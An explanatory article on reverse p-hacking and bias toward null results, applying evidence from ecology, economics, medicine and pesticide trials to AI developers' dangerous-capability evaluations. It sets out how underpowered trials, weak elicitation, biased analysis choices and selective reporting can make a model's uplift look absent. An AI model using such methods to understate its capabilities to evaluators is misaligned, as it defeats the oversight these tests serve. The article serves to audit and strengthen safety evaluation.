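# Reverse p-hacking and bias toward null results in AI safety reporting

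## Null results and why an AI developer may want one

Reverse p-hacking is adjusting how one collects or analyses data until a statistical test no longer shows a significant effect. In p-hacking, which is better known, a researcher who needs a discovery makes such adjustments until a significant effect appears. Most statistical tools for catching biased research are designed to detect p-hacking, because in most of science, researchers get published for discoveries. Safety testing reverses this incentive. A drug company hopes its trial will show no excess of heart attacks, and a company about to release an artificial intelligence (AI) model hopes its tests will show that the model does not help people build weapons.

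Researchers call such tests of AI models dangerous-capability evaluations. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, defines a dangerous capability as a skill that materially weakens some barrier on a credible path to harm. Many of the tests measure uplift, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines as the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, beyond what search engines, documents and ordinary software already provide.

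Studies of whether AI helps people plan or carry out laboratory work have had mixed results. In one study that CSIS describes, nonexperts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a trial where 153 participants did the laboratory work itself, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the whole sequence of steps. This is a null result, a test outcome with no statistically significant difference or effect. How reassuring a null result is depends on some basic statistics.

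### What a significance test can and cannot show

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real effect, such as that a drug does nothing or an AI model gives no help. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if that assumption were true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If they run 100 tests for effects that don't exist, about five will be significant by chance, and these are called false positives. A false negative is a test that misses a real effect. The 0.05 threshold limits only the rate of false positives, while the rate of false negatives depends on the test's power, the probability that it gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size is real.

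In a small invented trial, forty volunteers attempt a hard planning task, twenty with the internet alone and twenty with an AI model as well. Two people in the internet group (10%) and five in the AI group (25%) succeed. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.41. This means that if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide in about four trials out of ten. The company that ran the trial could truthfully report "no significant uplift".

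With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, 20 of 200 people would succeed without the model and 50 of 200 with it. The p-value would drop below 0.001, even though the model had not changed.

The small trial had little chance of detecting an effect. If the model truly raises success from 10% to 25%, a trial with twenty people per group reaches significance only about 14% of the time. To reach significance 95% of the time, the power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for uplift studies, the company would need about 175 people per group. The trial's 95% confidence interval, roughly the set of true differences compatible with the data, runs from the AI group doing 9 percentage points worse to doing 38 points better. That range includes both no effect and a quadrupling of the success rate.

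A null result can still be true and can be good evidence, but how strong it is depends on how likely the test was to detect a real effect. Suppose an observer thinks before the trial that there is a 50% chance the model provides this much uplift. A null result from the forty-person trial should lower that estimate only to about 47%, while one from a trial with 95% power should lower it to about 5%.

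Mistaking a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect has done damage before. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* (2017), a critique of significance thresholds, recounts a trial of the painkiller Vioxx in which Lisse and colleagues counted 10 thrombotic cardiovascular events (heart attacks and other clotting events) among patients on Vioxx and 7 among patients on naproxen, an older drug. The p-value was above 0.2, and they concluded that the results "demonstrated no difference". Merck, the manufacturer, later took Vioxx off the market and by August 2005 faced more than 4,200 lawsuits.

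*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) explains that running more tests makes a false positive more likely. With twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so that each of twenty tests must reach 0.0025 instead of 0.05. This reduces false positives but also lowers power, which would fall from 14% to under 1% in the forty-person trial above. That loss may be acceptable to a scientist looking for discoveries, but Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities, because missing a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They want researchers to publish uncorrected p-values alongside the corrected ones.

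### P-hacking and its mirror image

*Big little lies* (2023), a catalogue of p-hacking strategies, defines p-hacking as anything a researcher does to make a nonsignificant p-value significant. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (2014) describes a typical case, in which a researcher sees a promising trend that falls short of significance. They then collect more data and test again, remove a few outliers, convert the numbers to logarithms, or redefine the outcome. They stop when the p-value drops below 0.05, or when they run out of money, time or curiosity.

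Each of these p-hacking methods can also produce a null result. A researcher who does not want to find an effect can stop collecting data early, remove the outliers that account for the difference, or redefine the outcome so that fewer cases count.

Two names for this practice came into use within about seven months. One was null-hacking, which the psychologist John Protzko used in the title of a June 2018 preprint, *Null-hacking, a lurking problem in the open science movement*. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, adopted the term for the motivated pursuit of null results by researchers who repeat other people's experiments. By then psychologists had spent years exposing published findings that did not hold up, and a failed replication had become a good way to get noticed. Bryan and his co-authors argued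 that replicators therefore faced the same conflict between accuracy and career as the original researchers, except that their careers benefited from null results instead of positive ones.

The name "reverse P-hacking" comes from ecology. In *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019) looked at experiments in which researchers randomly assign animals to a treatment or control group, then check that the groups do not already differ in traits such as body size. Researchers would rather not find a significant difference, because it may lead a reviewer to doubt the whole experiment. Chance alone should produce significant differences in 5% of these checks, but the published record contained fewer. The team defined reverse p-hacking as manipulating data collection or analysis, for instance by adding or removing subjects, until the group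 differences become nonsignificant. A later glossary entry by Ross, *Reverse p-hacking*, limits the term to choices made during statistical analysis. The wider definition is more useful for AI testing, because developers make many decisions before they have any data to analyse.

Chuard and colleagues also distinguished reverse p-hacking from selective reporting, in which researchers publish the nonsignificant tests and leave out the significant ones without altering any of them. They could not rule out either explanation for the missing results, but they thought selective reporting, which also takes less work, was the simpler one.

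### Four ways to arrive at a null result

A test can be too small to detect a real effect, as in the hypothetical trial of forty people. Vaccaro and colleagues judged that existing uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, suffered from inadequate sample sizes, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

A test can also be insensitive, and adding participants won't fix that. Bryan and colleagues describe a study that compared different wordings of a letter asking for charitable donations. In the original, 11.8% of recipients gave something. The replication used a mass email, and fewer than 0.002% of recipients donated, so it could hardly show which wording worked better. The equivalent fault in AI testing is weak elicitation, where testers don't do enough with prompting, tools and fine-tuning to draw out a model's best performance. Anthropic (2026), in the public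 history of its safety policy, records a lapse of this sort from 2024. Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, where testers keep the best of several attempts. Both omissions could only lower the scores, though the company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

Analysis can bias a result even when the data are sound. *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)* (2017) identifies at least 15 analytic choices in a typical psychology experiment, such as which participants to exclude, how to treat missing values and which other variables to adjust for. Many of the options are defensible, and the bias comes from choosing among them according to the result they produce. Bryan and colleagues add that a researcher can write some choices that favour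 a null result into a plan before seeing any data, such as a needlessly strict significance criterion, or so many adjusting variables that the estimates become unstable. Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan in advance, is science's main defence against p-hacking, but it does not prevent bias that is already written into the plan.

Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every published result is accurate. A developer might run ten evaluations, find a worrying result in two, and publish only the other eight. An audit of those eight would find no errors, and only someone who knew that ten had been run could detect the omission.

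Null results are in one respect easier to get than discoveries. A p-hacker usually has to do something to get a significant result, but carelessness alone will often produce a null one, because small samples, noisy scoring and half-hearted prompting all tend to hide a real difference.

### What a dangerous finding costs a developer

The large AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would worry them and what they would do in response. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* linked test results to release most plainly. The company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds that existing protections sufficed. If the model had passed a threshold, the company first had to put in place stricter security and misuse safeguards, known as ASL-3, and run a further assessment. A finding that the capability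 was absent therefore spared the company extra engineering and a possible delay.

The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and is looser. One threshold covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Another covers models that could replace the company's own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. For a model past that research threshold, Anthropic plans comprehensive logging of critical development work, ambitious security projects and risk reports with outside review. But it commits to a full external review only when a report covers models past that threshold and is heavily redacted. A conclusion that no model has passed the research threshold removes that obligation, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust,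 which has an oversight role at the company, can still ask for a review.

Much then depends on who judges the risk and by what test. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company also states that it cannot yet give specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This leaves open the choices through which a null result can arise, though the company may have good reasons for it when the technology changes every few months.

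Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit unconditionally to the latter. If crossing a threshold no longer automatically delays a release, this loosening also gives the company less to gain from finding that it hasn't crossed one. Strict thresholds protect the public better when the measurement is honest, but they also give the company more to lose from measuring honestly.

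Vaccaro and colleagues cite similar promises from other developers. OpenAI has undertaken to track whether its models give novices meaningful help towards biological threats, and Google to track help with major cyberattacks. The EU's AI Act adds a further burden by obliging providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines and limits on market access.

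All of these reasons arise because false positives and false negatives harm different people. A false positive immediately delays the developer's revenue and leads it to add unnecessary safeguards, while the harm from a false negative falls mostly on other people, later, and perhaps in a form that nobody can trace to the test.

### Pressures in the other direction

Developers also have reasons to find danger, or at least to be seen looking for it, because customers, staff and governments value a reputation for caution. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the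 company was holding back its latest model for six weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. A company that wanted null results above all else would not do this. But a public pause improves a developer's reputation, while quietly enlarging a trial from forty people to 350 does almost nothing for it, so concern for reputation encourages visible caution more reliably than it encourages sensitive tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong, and he proposes principles for legislation.

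The effect of liability is less clear. Lawsuits like the 4,200 against Merck give a company reason to want tests that find a problem before its customers do. But a document showing that the company found a hazard and released the product anyway is probably worse in court than one showing that it looked and found nothing. The threat of lawsuits encourages thorough testing most when the company expects the harm to come to light regardless.

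Developers also have a commercial reason to make their models seem powerful, though its strength varies by field. A model that finds software vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders, and CSIS lists products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft that use the same skills for defence. A high score on a hacking test can therefore serve as advertising. Few customers want help with pathogens, so the incentive to report a null result is likely to be stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. A developer can also advertise a model's general ability while reporting that it has crossed no specific threshold.

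The net effect of these pressures will differ between companies and tests, and an incentive is not evidence that anyone acted on it. Bias also doesn't require an intent to deceive. Chuard and colleagues describe p-hacking as active but "not necessarily conscious", and they note that a test result can be left out without anyone deliberately hiding it. A team that expects its model to be harmless will tend to check a surprising positive result for errors and accept an expected null result. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but the errors that remain will mostly favor null results. Harder judgments leave more room for this bias. In February 2026, when Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, it added that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

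Bryan and colleagues also had a stake, because they were defending one of Bryan's published findings against a failed replication. They disclosed this and reanalysed the data with two methods meant to limit the influence of their own choices.

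## Evidence that authors underreport unwanted significant results

To show that researchers suppress unwelcome significant results, one has to know how many there should have been. That number is usually unknown because it depends on how many real effects exist and how large they are. Comparisons of groups before a randomised experiment starts are an exception. Experimenters assign subjects at random, so any difference between the groups at that point is due to chance, and the share of tests that should come out significant is predictable.

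### The 5% benchmark

Many researchers use what economists call a balance test to check that their randomised groups were alike at the start, for instance in age or body size. If there is no true difference and the test suits the data, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% fall below 0.05. Snyder and Zhuo (2023) explain in *Examining Selection Pressures in the Publication Process* that this holds for small and large studies alike. Because a balance test has no real effect to detect, low power cannot explain a shortage of significant results.

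Placebo tests extend the idea to studies without random assignment. Researchers repeat their main analysis where they should find no effect. For example, an economist who estimates how a 2010 tax cut affected employment might rerun the analysis as if the cut had happened in 2005. A significant "effect" would suggest that the method is picking up something other than the tax cut. Some placebo tests will expose real flaws and push the share of significant results above 5%, so a share below 5% is stronger evidence of underreporting than it would be under random assignment.

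The benchmark works only on large collections of tests. A paper that reports every balance test can easily have no significant ones, so a shortage of significant results across hundreds of papers does not show which authors left some out.

### Missing differences in animal experiments

Chuard and colleagues preregistered their study and examined 1,805 articles published between 1990 and 2018 in three leading behavioural ecology journals. They found 250 articles with usable results, containing 510 tests for differences between groups. Four of the 250 articles (1.6%) reported a significant difference. At a rate of 5%, 12.5 would be expected, and a shortfall this large would occur by chance about once in 200 times (P = 0.005).

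This comparison understated the shortfall of significant results in the ecologists' articles. The team counted an article as significant if any of its tests was, and an article with two independent tests has nearly a 10% chance of at least one significant result, so the expected number of significant articles was higher than 12.5. When the team instead drew one test at random from each article, usually only two articles (0.8%) had a significant result.

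They also looked for signs of reverse p-hacking. A researcher who starts with a p-value of 0.03 and removes animals one at a time until the difference is no longer significant would probably stop soon after passing 0.05. If many researchers did this, p-values would pile up just above 0.05. The team took the 427 p-values that articles gave to at least two decimal places and compared the number between 0.05 and 0.10 with the number between 0.10 and 0.15. They found no pile-up. The lower band had fewer p-values, so the shortage extended up to 0.10.

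This pattern fits selective reporting better than reverse p-hacking. An author who leaves out awkward results may also leave out a p-value of 0.07, which readers often call "marginally significant". But the absence of a bump is only weak evidence against reverse p-hacking, as the team later recognised. Replacing several animals at once could move a p-value from 0.03 to 0.40, far above the range they examined.

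Chuard and colleagues also estimated that up to 371 other articles had measured traits of this kind without reporting any test of them, though they called this count subjective. Some of their authors probably never ran a test, and others may have run one and left it out. If the 246 articles with null results are the 95% that honest reporting would produce, there should also be about 13 with significant results, nine more than the team found. Nine unreported significant results among the 371 other articles would account for the whole shortage.

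The team could not tell whether the practice was becoming more or less common. With only four significant articles, their comparison of publication dates had 15% power to detect a medium-sized difference.

### Placebo tests in economics

Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, looked for a similar shortage in papers published in 11 journals between 2009 and 2021. They preregistered their analysis, and a research assistant withheld the list of candidate papers until they had posted the plan. Of 540 papers that mentioned placebo tests, they kept 377 in which the authors expected no effect and would treat a null result as support for their method. A typical paper had eight such tests. Because tests within a paper are related, they calculated the share of significant results in each paper and averaged those shares.

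The most damaging placebo result is a significant effect in the same direction as the main finding, because it suggests that the method would have produced that finding even without a real effect. Chance should produce such a result in 2.5% of tests, but the average rate was 1.29% (P < 0.00001 for the difference). Counting both directions, 3.10% of placebo tests were significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

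Some authors present a significant placebo effect in the opposite direction as support for their design, so they have less reason to hide it. Such results made up 1.82% of tests, which the team could not distinguish from the expected 2.5%. This might suggest that authors mainly hide the results that hurt them most, but the gap between 1.29% and 1.82% could easily be chance (P = 0.22). When the team excluded results from five papers that they had been unsure about including, both figures fell to about 1.2%, half the expected rate.

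In at least 98.9% of the papers, the authors concluded that the placebo tests supported their research design. Because almost every published study passes these tests, they give readers little help in telling good studies from bad ones.

### How many balance tests went missing

Snyder and Zhuo collected a larger sample of 29,776 tests from 893 articles in 59 economics journals, published between 2005 and 2015. They call these "sniff tests", because a significant result is bad news for the author and the standards for passing are informal. Their most useful subset contains 2,953 balance tests from randomised trials in which the researchers probably could not redraw the groups until they matched, for example because a public lottery assigned the treatment.

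In that subset, 15% of p-values should have been below 0.15, but only 10.3% were. How much suppression this implies depends on what the authors did. Of 1,000 honestly reported tests, 150 would have p-values below 0.15. If authors adjusted some analyses until the p-values rose above 0.15, the total would stay at 1,000, and they would have to adjust 47 of the 150, or 31%, to leave 103. If authors left tests out instead, the total would shrink too, so they would have to drop about 52 of the 150, or about 35%, to bring the share down to 10.3%. Snyder and Zhuo calculated bounds of 30.8% and 34.4% from unrounded data.

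The range between these bounds is narrow, but it covers only the uncertainty about how results were suppressed. The lower bound has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 15%. The estimate also depends on the choice of statistical model. In an earlier version of the study, *Sniff Tests in Economics*, Snyder and Zhuo (2018) estimated that 45% of failed balance tests had gone unpublished.

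In the later version, too few balance tests had p-values between 0.05 and 0.15 (5.8% instead of the expected 10%). One would expect suppression of significant results to reduce the share below 0.05, but that share was 4.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 5%. A few trials with faulty randomisation may have added p-values near zero and hidden some suppression there, but the data are not sufficient to confirm this.

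The sample also contained 16,063 placebo tests, specification checks and other tests where the true effect could not be assumed to be zero. Of their p-values, 9.1% were below 0.05, nearly twice the benchmark, so many of these studies evidently had flaws. Authors may still have hidden a large share of their bad results, because published p-values reflect only the net effect of flaws, which produce low p-values, and suppression, which removes some of them. Snyder and Zhuo could not work out a useful range for the suppression rate in this group, though the 2018 version had estimated it at up to 91%. They could conclude only that at least 40% of the low p-values came from genuine flaws if authors had suppressed results at the same rate as in the randomised trials.

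Dreber and colleagues' figure of 3.10% probably differs largely because they counted only tests that the papers' authors expected to show no effect.

### Other reasons for a shortage

Some experimenters deliberately balance their groups. An ecologist can rank the animals by size and assign them to the groups in turn, which makes a significant difference in size very unlikely. If some of the 250 ecology experiments used such a method, underreporting did not cause all of the shortage. Snyder and Zhuo tested this explanation in economics by separating trials in which researchers balanced the groups, or might have, from trials with no balancing. The p-values in the first set followed the benchmark closely, while the trials with no balancing had too few low p-values. Balancing should produce the opposite pattern. Suppression does not easily explain the result either, since authors have no obvious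 reason to hide bad results only when they could not balance their groups. The unbalanced trials came from just 85 articles, so chance may have played a part.

An unsuitable statistical test may also produce too few significant results. In simulations reported in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, t tests on skewed data gave p-values below 0.05 only 3.7% of the time. Exact tests on small counts can give far fewer. In a trial with twenty people per group and a true success rate of 10% in both, Fisher's exact test is significant only about 1.2% of the time, because few combinations of such small numbers reach the threshold. A field that relied on small samples and exact tests would therefore report few significant differences even if no one suppressed any. This could explain part of the shortage in ecology, but it is a less likely explanation in economics,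 where datasets tend to be larger.

Related tests are a smaller problem. If heavier animals are also longer, tests of weight and length will tend to be significant together, but the average share of significant tests stays at 5%. The uncertainty is greater, though, because ten related tests carry less information than ten independent ones. All three teams allowed for this by drawing one test per article, averaging within papers or adjusting their standard errors.

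In the ecology articles, some authors tested up to 17 traits and then wrote only "all NS", for "not significant". Chuard and colleagues could count these articles among the 250, but could not include the results in their distribution of exact p-values. The most common such statement was "P > 0.05", so some of the p-values that seem to be missing between 0.05 and 0.10 may have been reported this way. This does not affect the finding of four articles instead of the expected 12.5. In economics, Dreber and colleagues reached the same conclusions after excluding the five papers that reported null results without giving the number of tests.

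Referees may also remove unwanted significant results. A referee who sees unbalanced groups can recommend rejection, and the significant test then goes unpublished with the rest of the paper. Chuard and colleagues thought this happened only occasionally, and neither of the economics teams could separate it from suppression by authors. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) examined journal submissions and found that peer review had little effect on the distribution of results, and that suspicious clusters of p-values were already present in the submitted manuscripts. This suggests that authors do most of the selecting, but the data concern main findings, where authors want significance, so the question remains open for balance tests.

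### Medical trials

If authors generally suppress unwanted significant results, the habit should also appear in medicine, where journals publish thousands of randomised trials with tables comparing the groups at the start. Medical statisticians discourage significance tests on these tables because any difference between properly randomised groups is due to chance. Authors who report no test may therefore be following good advice, which is another reason not to infer too much from the 371 ecology articles that report none.

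De Cassai, Dost and colleagues (2025), in *The Enduring Table 1 Fallacy*, examined 2,453 trials in anaesthesia and pain medicine and found that nearly half reported such tests anyway. Of 11,516 tests, 424 (3.7%) were significant, compared with about 576 expected by chance. The team suggested that some investigators had reported only their nonsignificant results. They thought nobody had identified this bias before, so they seem to have arrived at the idea independently of Chuard and colleagues, who described it six years earlier. Their evidence is weaker than Chuard's because they treated all the tests as independent, and because the simulation produced the same 3.7% rate from skewed data alone.

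Sherry, Msaouel and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and implications of significance testing for baseline covariate imbalance*, found 59 significant results among 2,353 tests of baseline differences in cancer trials. They rounded this to 3% and described it as close to the expected 5%. The unrounded share is 2.5%, half the expected rate, and a shortfall that large would be extremely unlikely if the tests were independent. However, they pointed out that many trials use randomisation methods designed to keep the groups similar, which would lower the rate even if no results were suppressed.

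The table compares the five collections at the usual threshold of 0.05. The last column shows the share of expected significant results that is missing, assuming the true effect was always zero.

| Study | Field and unit | Significant | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuard and colleagues | Behavioural ecology, 250 articles | 1.6% | 68% |
| Dreber and colleagues | Economics, placebo tests in 377 papers | 3.1% | 38% |
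| Snyder and Zhuo | Economics, 2,953 balance tests | 4.6% | 8% |
| De Cassai and colleagues | Anaesthesia and pain, 11,516 tests | 3.7% | 26% |
| Sherry and colleagues | Cancer, 2,353 tests | 2.5% | 50% |

All five rates are below 5%, which would be unlikely if the errors were random. But the shortfall varies too much for a single suppression rate to describe researchers in general.

A different method gave the opposite result. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, examined 568 trials of all kinds indexed by a medical database in February 2022. Instead of using the authors' own tests, they recalculated the p-values from the averages and spreads in the published tables and combined them into one value per trial. The groups differed more than they should have in 18.3% of the trials, compared with an expected 5%. Correcting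 for likely reporting errors reduced this to 14.3%, and assuming very strong correlations between the measured traits reduced it to 8.1%. The excess may also reflect faulty randomisation or fraud.

These findings can be compatible. If an author omits a test but still reports the averages, readers can find the imbalance by recalculating it. If authors had usually altered the data or dropped whole variables to make the groups look alike, Klang and Olsson should have found too few differences. Their result therefore gives some support to Chuard and colleagues' view that underreporting happens mainly through omitted tests, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from other fields and trials.

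### What carries over to AI

These studies show that researchers in several fields probably leave out significant results that embarrass them, even when little more than a referee's good opinion is at stake. An AI developer whose release depends on a null result has a stronger incentive, and it usually decides itself what to publish. AI is also making selective reporting easier. *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* (2026) argues that language models make it easier to run many versions of an analysis, so the checks in a published table are increasingly selected from a larger set.

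There is no good reason to apply the suppression rates of 31% from economics or 68% from ecology to AI safety reports. A balance test is a side check that supports a paper's main claim, while a dangerous-capability evaluation often is the main claim, and it may attract more scrutiny inside the company as well as more pressure.

The larger difficulty is that the benchmark assumes a true effect of zero, and nobody knows that an AI model's true uplift is zero, which is what the trial is meant to measure. If a developer reports twenty tests and none is significant, the model may be harmless, the tests may be too small, or the developer may have left out significant results. Reporting some significant results does not rule out suppression either. In economics tests with unknown true effects, Snyder and Zhuo found more low p-values than the benchmark would produce, but they could not tell how many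 others the researchers had removed.

The 5% benchmark does apply to the balance tests in an uplift trial, which compare the groups' characteristics at the start. If researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, any initial differences in education or laboratory experience are due to chance. A shortage of significant differences across many trials would then suggest selective reporting, though only of the balance tests. Applying the benchmark to the capability results requires other methods, which a later section examines.

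## Safety tests too small to find harm

Unlike a balance test, a test of whether a product is harmful may have a real effect to find. A small test will often miss that effect, even if nobody adjusts the analysis or leaves anything out. A set of pesticide trials on honeybees shows how this happens. The manufacturer later shared its raw data, so outside statisticians could work out how much harm the trials might have missed.

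### The Syngenta honeybee trials

Thiamethoxam is a neonicotinoid insecticide that farmers often apply as a coating on seeds. The growing plant absorbs it, and traces reach the nectar and pollen. *A Four-Year Field Program Investigating Long-Term Effects of Repeated Exposure* (Pilling, Campbell and colleagues, 2013) describes trials that Syngenta, the manufacturer of thiamethoxam, ran in France for regulators. At each location, the team sowed one field with treated seed and another, about 2 kilometres away, with untreated seed. They put six hives beside each field while the crop flowered, kept them in woodland for the rest of the year, and repeated this for four years. The trials used two locations for oilseed rape and three for maize.

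This design used 60 hives, but the soil, weather and wild flowers around a field affect all six of its hives together. The independent unit is therefore the field, and the rape trial had only two pairs of fields. Pilling and his co-authors acknowledged that, with so few fields, a formal analysis could detect only very large effects and might mislead readers, so they ran no significance tests and drew no error bars. They judged from graphs that the treated and untreated colonies were similar, and concluded that the treatment posed a "low risk" to honeybees. The paper appeared in October 2013, weeks before the European Union restricted neonicotinoids.

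Hoppe, Safer and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of a neonicotinoid pesticide on honey bee colonies*, objected that nobody could draw conclusions from averages reported without a measure of variation. They also counted 42 lost colonies over the four years, 70% of the starting number. Campbell, Coulson and colleagues (2015), in *Authors’ response on Hoppe et al. (2015)*, replied for Syngenta that annual losses were normal for Europe, at 14.8% for treated colonies and 16% for untreated ones.

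That comparison contains a mistake. Their table lists 17 untreated and 21 treated colonies lost in the maize trials, but they divided the untreated losses by four years and the treated losses by five. Dividing both by five lowers the overall loss for untreated colonies to 13.6%, so the treated colonies did slightly worse, not slightly better. The mistake favoured the company, which may be why nobody there caught it. The difference is too small to mean much, and a disease outbreak at one site accounts for three of the treated losses and one of the untreated.

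### How much harm the trials could have missed

Schick, Greenwood and Buckland (2017), in *An experiment on the impact of a neonicotinoid pesticide on honeybees*, reanalysed Syngenta's data. They averaged over hives and years to get one number per measurement for each field, which left four data points for rape and six for maize. They then estimated the effect of treatment with 95% confidence intervals. Such an interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate when there is plenty of data, but 4.3 in the maize trial and 12.7 in the rape trial.

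For oilseed rape, 25 of the 32 estimated effects lay between −10% and +10%, but 30 of the intervals extended below −20% and 28 extended above +20%. Schick and his co-authors regarded a 10% effect as probably large enough to cause concern and a 20% effect as certainly large enough. The oilseed rape data were therefore compatible with serious harm, no effect or a substantial benefit. The maize intervals were narrower, but about four-fifths of them still extended below −20%.

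Only 4 of the 64 tests across both crops were significant, about what chance would produce. Syngenta could have run these tests and truthfully reported almost no significant effects, and readers would have learned as little as they did from the graphs. Schick and colleagues argued that looking at graphs cannot solve the problem, because the graphs contain the same data. If the data are too weak for a formal analysis, any conclusion experts draw from them mostly reflects what the experts already believed.

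Syngenta made three main arguments in its reply, *Authors response on Schick et al. 2017* (Campbell, Coulson and Ward, 2017). First, four or six data points could not support any reliable analysis, including that of Schick et al., and other defensible statistical models might have given very different limits. Second, international guidelines accepted that replicating such large fields was impractical and called for expert judgement. Third, the low-risk conclusion also rested on residue levels, which were below 1 nanogram per gram in pollen and 0.5 in nectar, so a foraging bee would take in at most about 1.4% of the acutely toxic dose each day.

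The first argument does not justify the original conclusion, because data that cannot support an interval cannot support a finding of similarity either. The chemistry is better evidence, and makes it unlikely that the treated crops poisoned many bees outright. It is weaker evidence about slower harms, such as foragers failing to find their way back to the hive, which a field trial is supposed to detect. A regulator could reasonably have accepted the low-risk conclusion on the chemistry alone, but the colony data would then have added little.

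Syngenta and its competitor Bayer later paid for a much larger experiment at 33 sites in Hungary, Germany and Britain, reported in *Country-specific effects of neonicotinoid pesticides on honey bees and wild bees* (Woodcock, Bullock and colleagues, 2017). In Hungary, colonies near crops treated with clothianidin, another neonicotinoid, had 24% fewer workers after the winter than colonies near untreated crops. Thiamethoxam had no significant effect there. The German colonies showed no effect after winter, and in Britain so many colonies died that the team could not formally analyse worker numbers. Syngenta may therefore have been right about thiamethoxam and honeybees, but with only four Hungarian sites per treatment, this null result is also weak evidence.

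### The price of a sensitive trial

In 2013, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) issued guidance requiring field trials to be able to detect a 7% reduction in bee colony size with 80% power at the 0.05 significance threshold. EFSA's experts had judged reductions below about 7% to be negligible. The agency applied the same limit in its 2018 reassessment of thiamethoxam, *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment for bees*.

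*Replication, effect sizes and identifying the biological impacts of pesticides on bees* (Woodcock, Heard and colleagues, 2016) used data from a Swedish field experiment to estimate what this would take. A trial would need 68 pairs of treated and untreated sites and cost more than €10.3 million a year, compared with about €40 million in total to develop a typical pesticide. Detecting a 15% reduction would take 13 pairs, and detecting a 20% reduction would take seven. These figures roughly follow the general rule that halving the effect a test must detect quadruples the sample it needs.

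Bakker (2015) argued against the rule in *Design and analysis of field studies with bees*. Even EFSA's example, which assumed little variation between hives, needed 28 fields and 196 colonies. If each field must be 4 kilometres from the next, with no other flowering crop nearby, the trial would take up more than 35,000 hectares. Bakker also objected that the 7% limit came from expert judgement with little published reasoning, and that healthy colonies vary by more than this from month to month.

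Both critiques came from people with some connection to the industry. Bakker managed a testing company in the Eurofins group, which had worked on the Syngenta trials, though the paper gave a personal view. Woodcock's team wrote theirs while preparing the experiment that Syngenta and Bayer funded, and stated that the sponsors had no part in it. The practical difficulties are still real. EFSA's *Bees and pesticides* explains that risk managers from the European Commission and member states have since agreed on a limit of 10%. By the same rule, a trial would need about 33 pairs of sites to detect a 10% reduction.

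A 7% loss may still be harmful even if a trial large enough to detect it costs too much. If nobody will pay for 68 pairs of sites, regulators can tolerate a larger undetected loss or rely on other evidence, but they should say which they have chosen. The Syngenta team had two or three pairs and described the risk as low without saying how large a loss they had ruled out.

### When a model never fails

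Trials on an AI model usually cost far less than trials on bees, and they often end with no failures. A tester might make 100 dangerous requests and get no harmful answer. A model that fails occasionally can also pass 100 trials by luck, so this result doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

The largest rate that remains plausible is easy to calculate. If the model fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes one trial with probability 1 − p and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

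p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A shortcut is to take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The table shows what clean runs of various lengths can rule out.

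| Trials, all clean | Upper bound on failure rate | Shortcut 3/n | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 98% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.15% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 5% |

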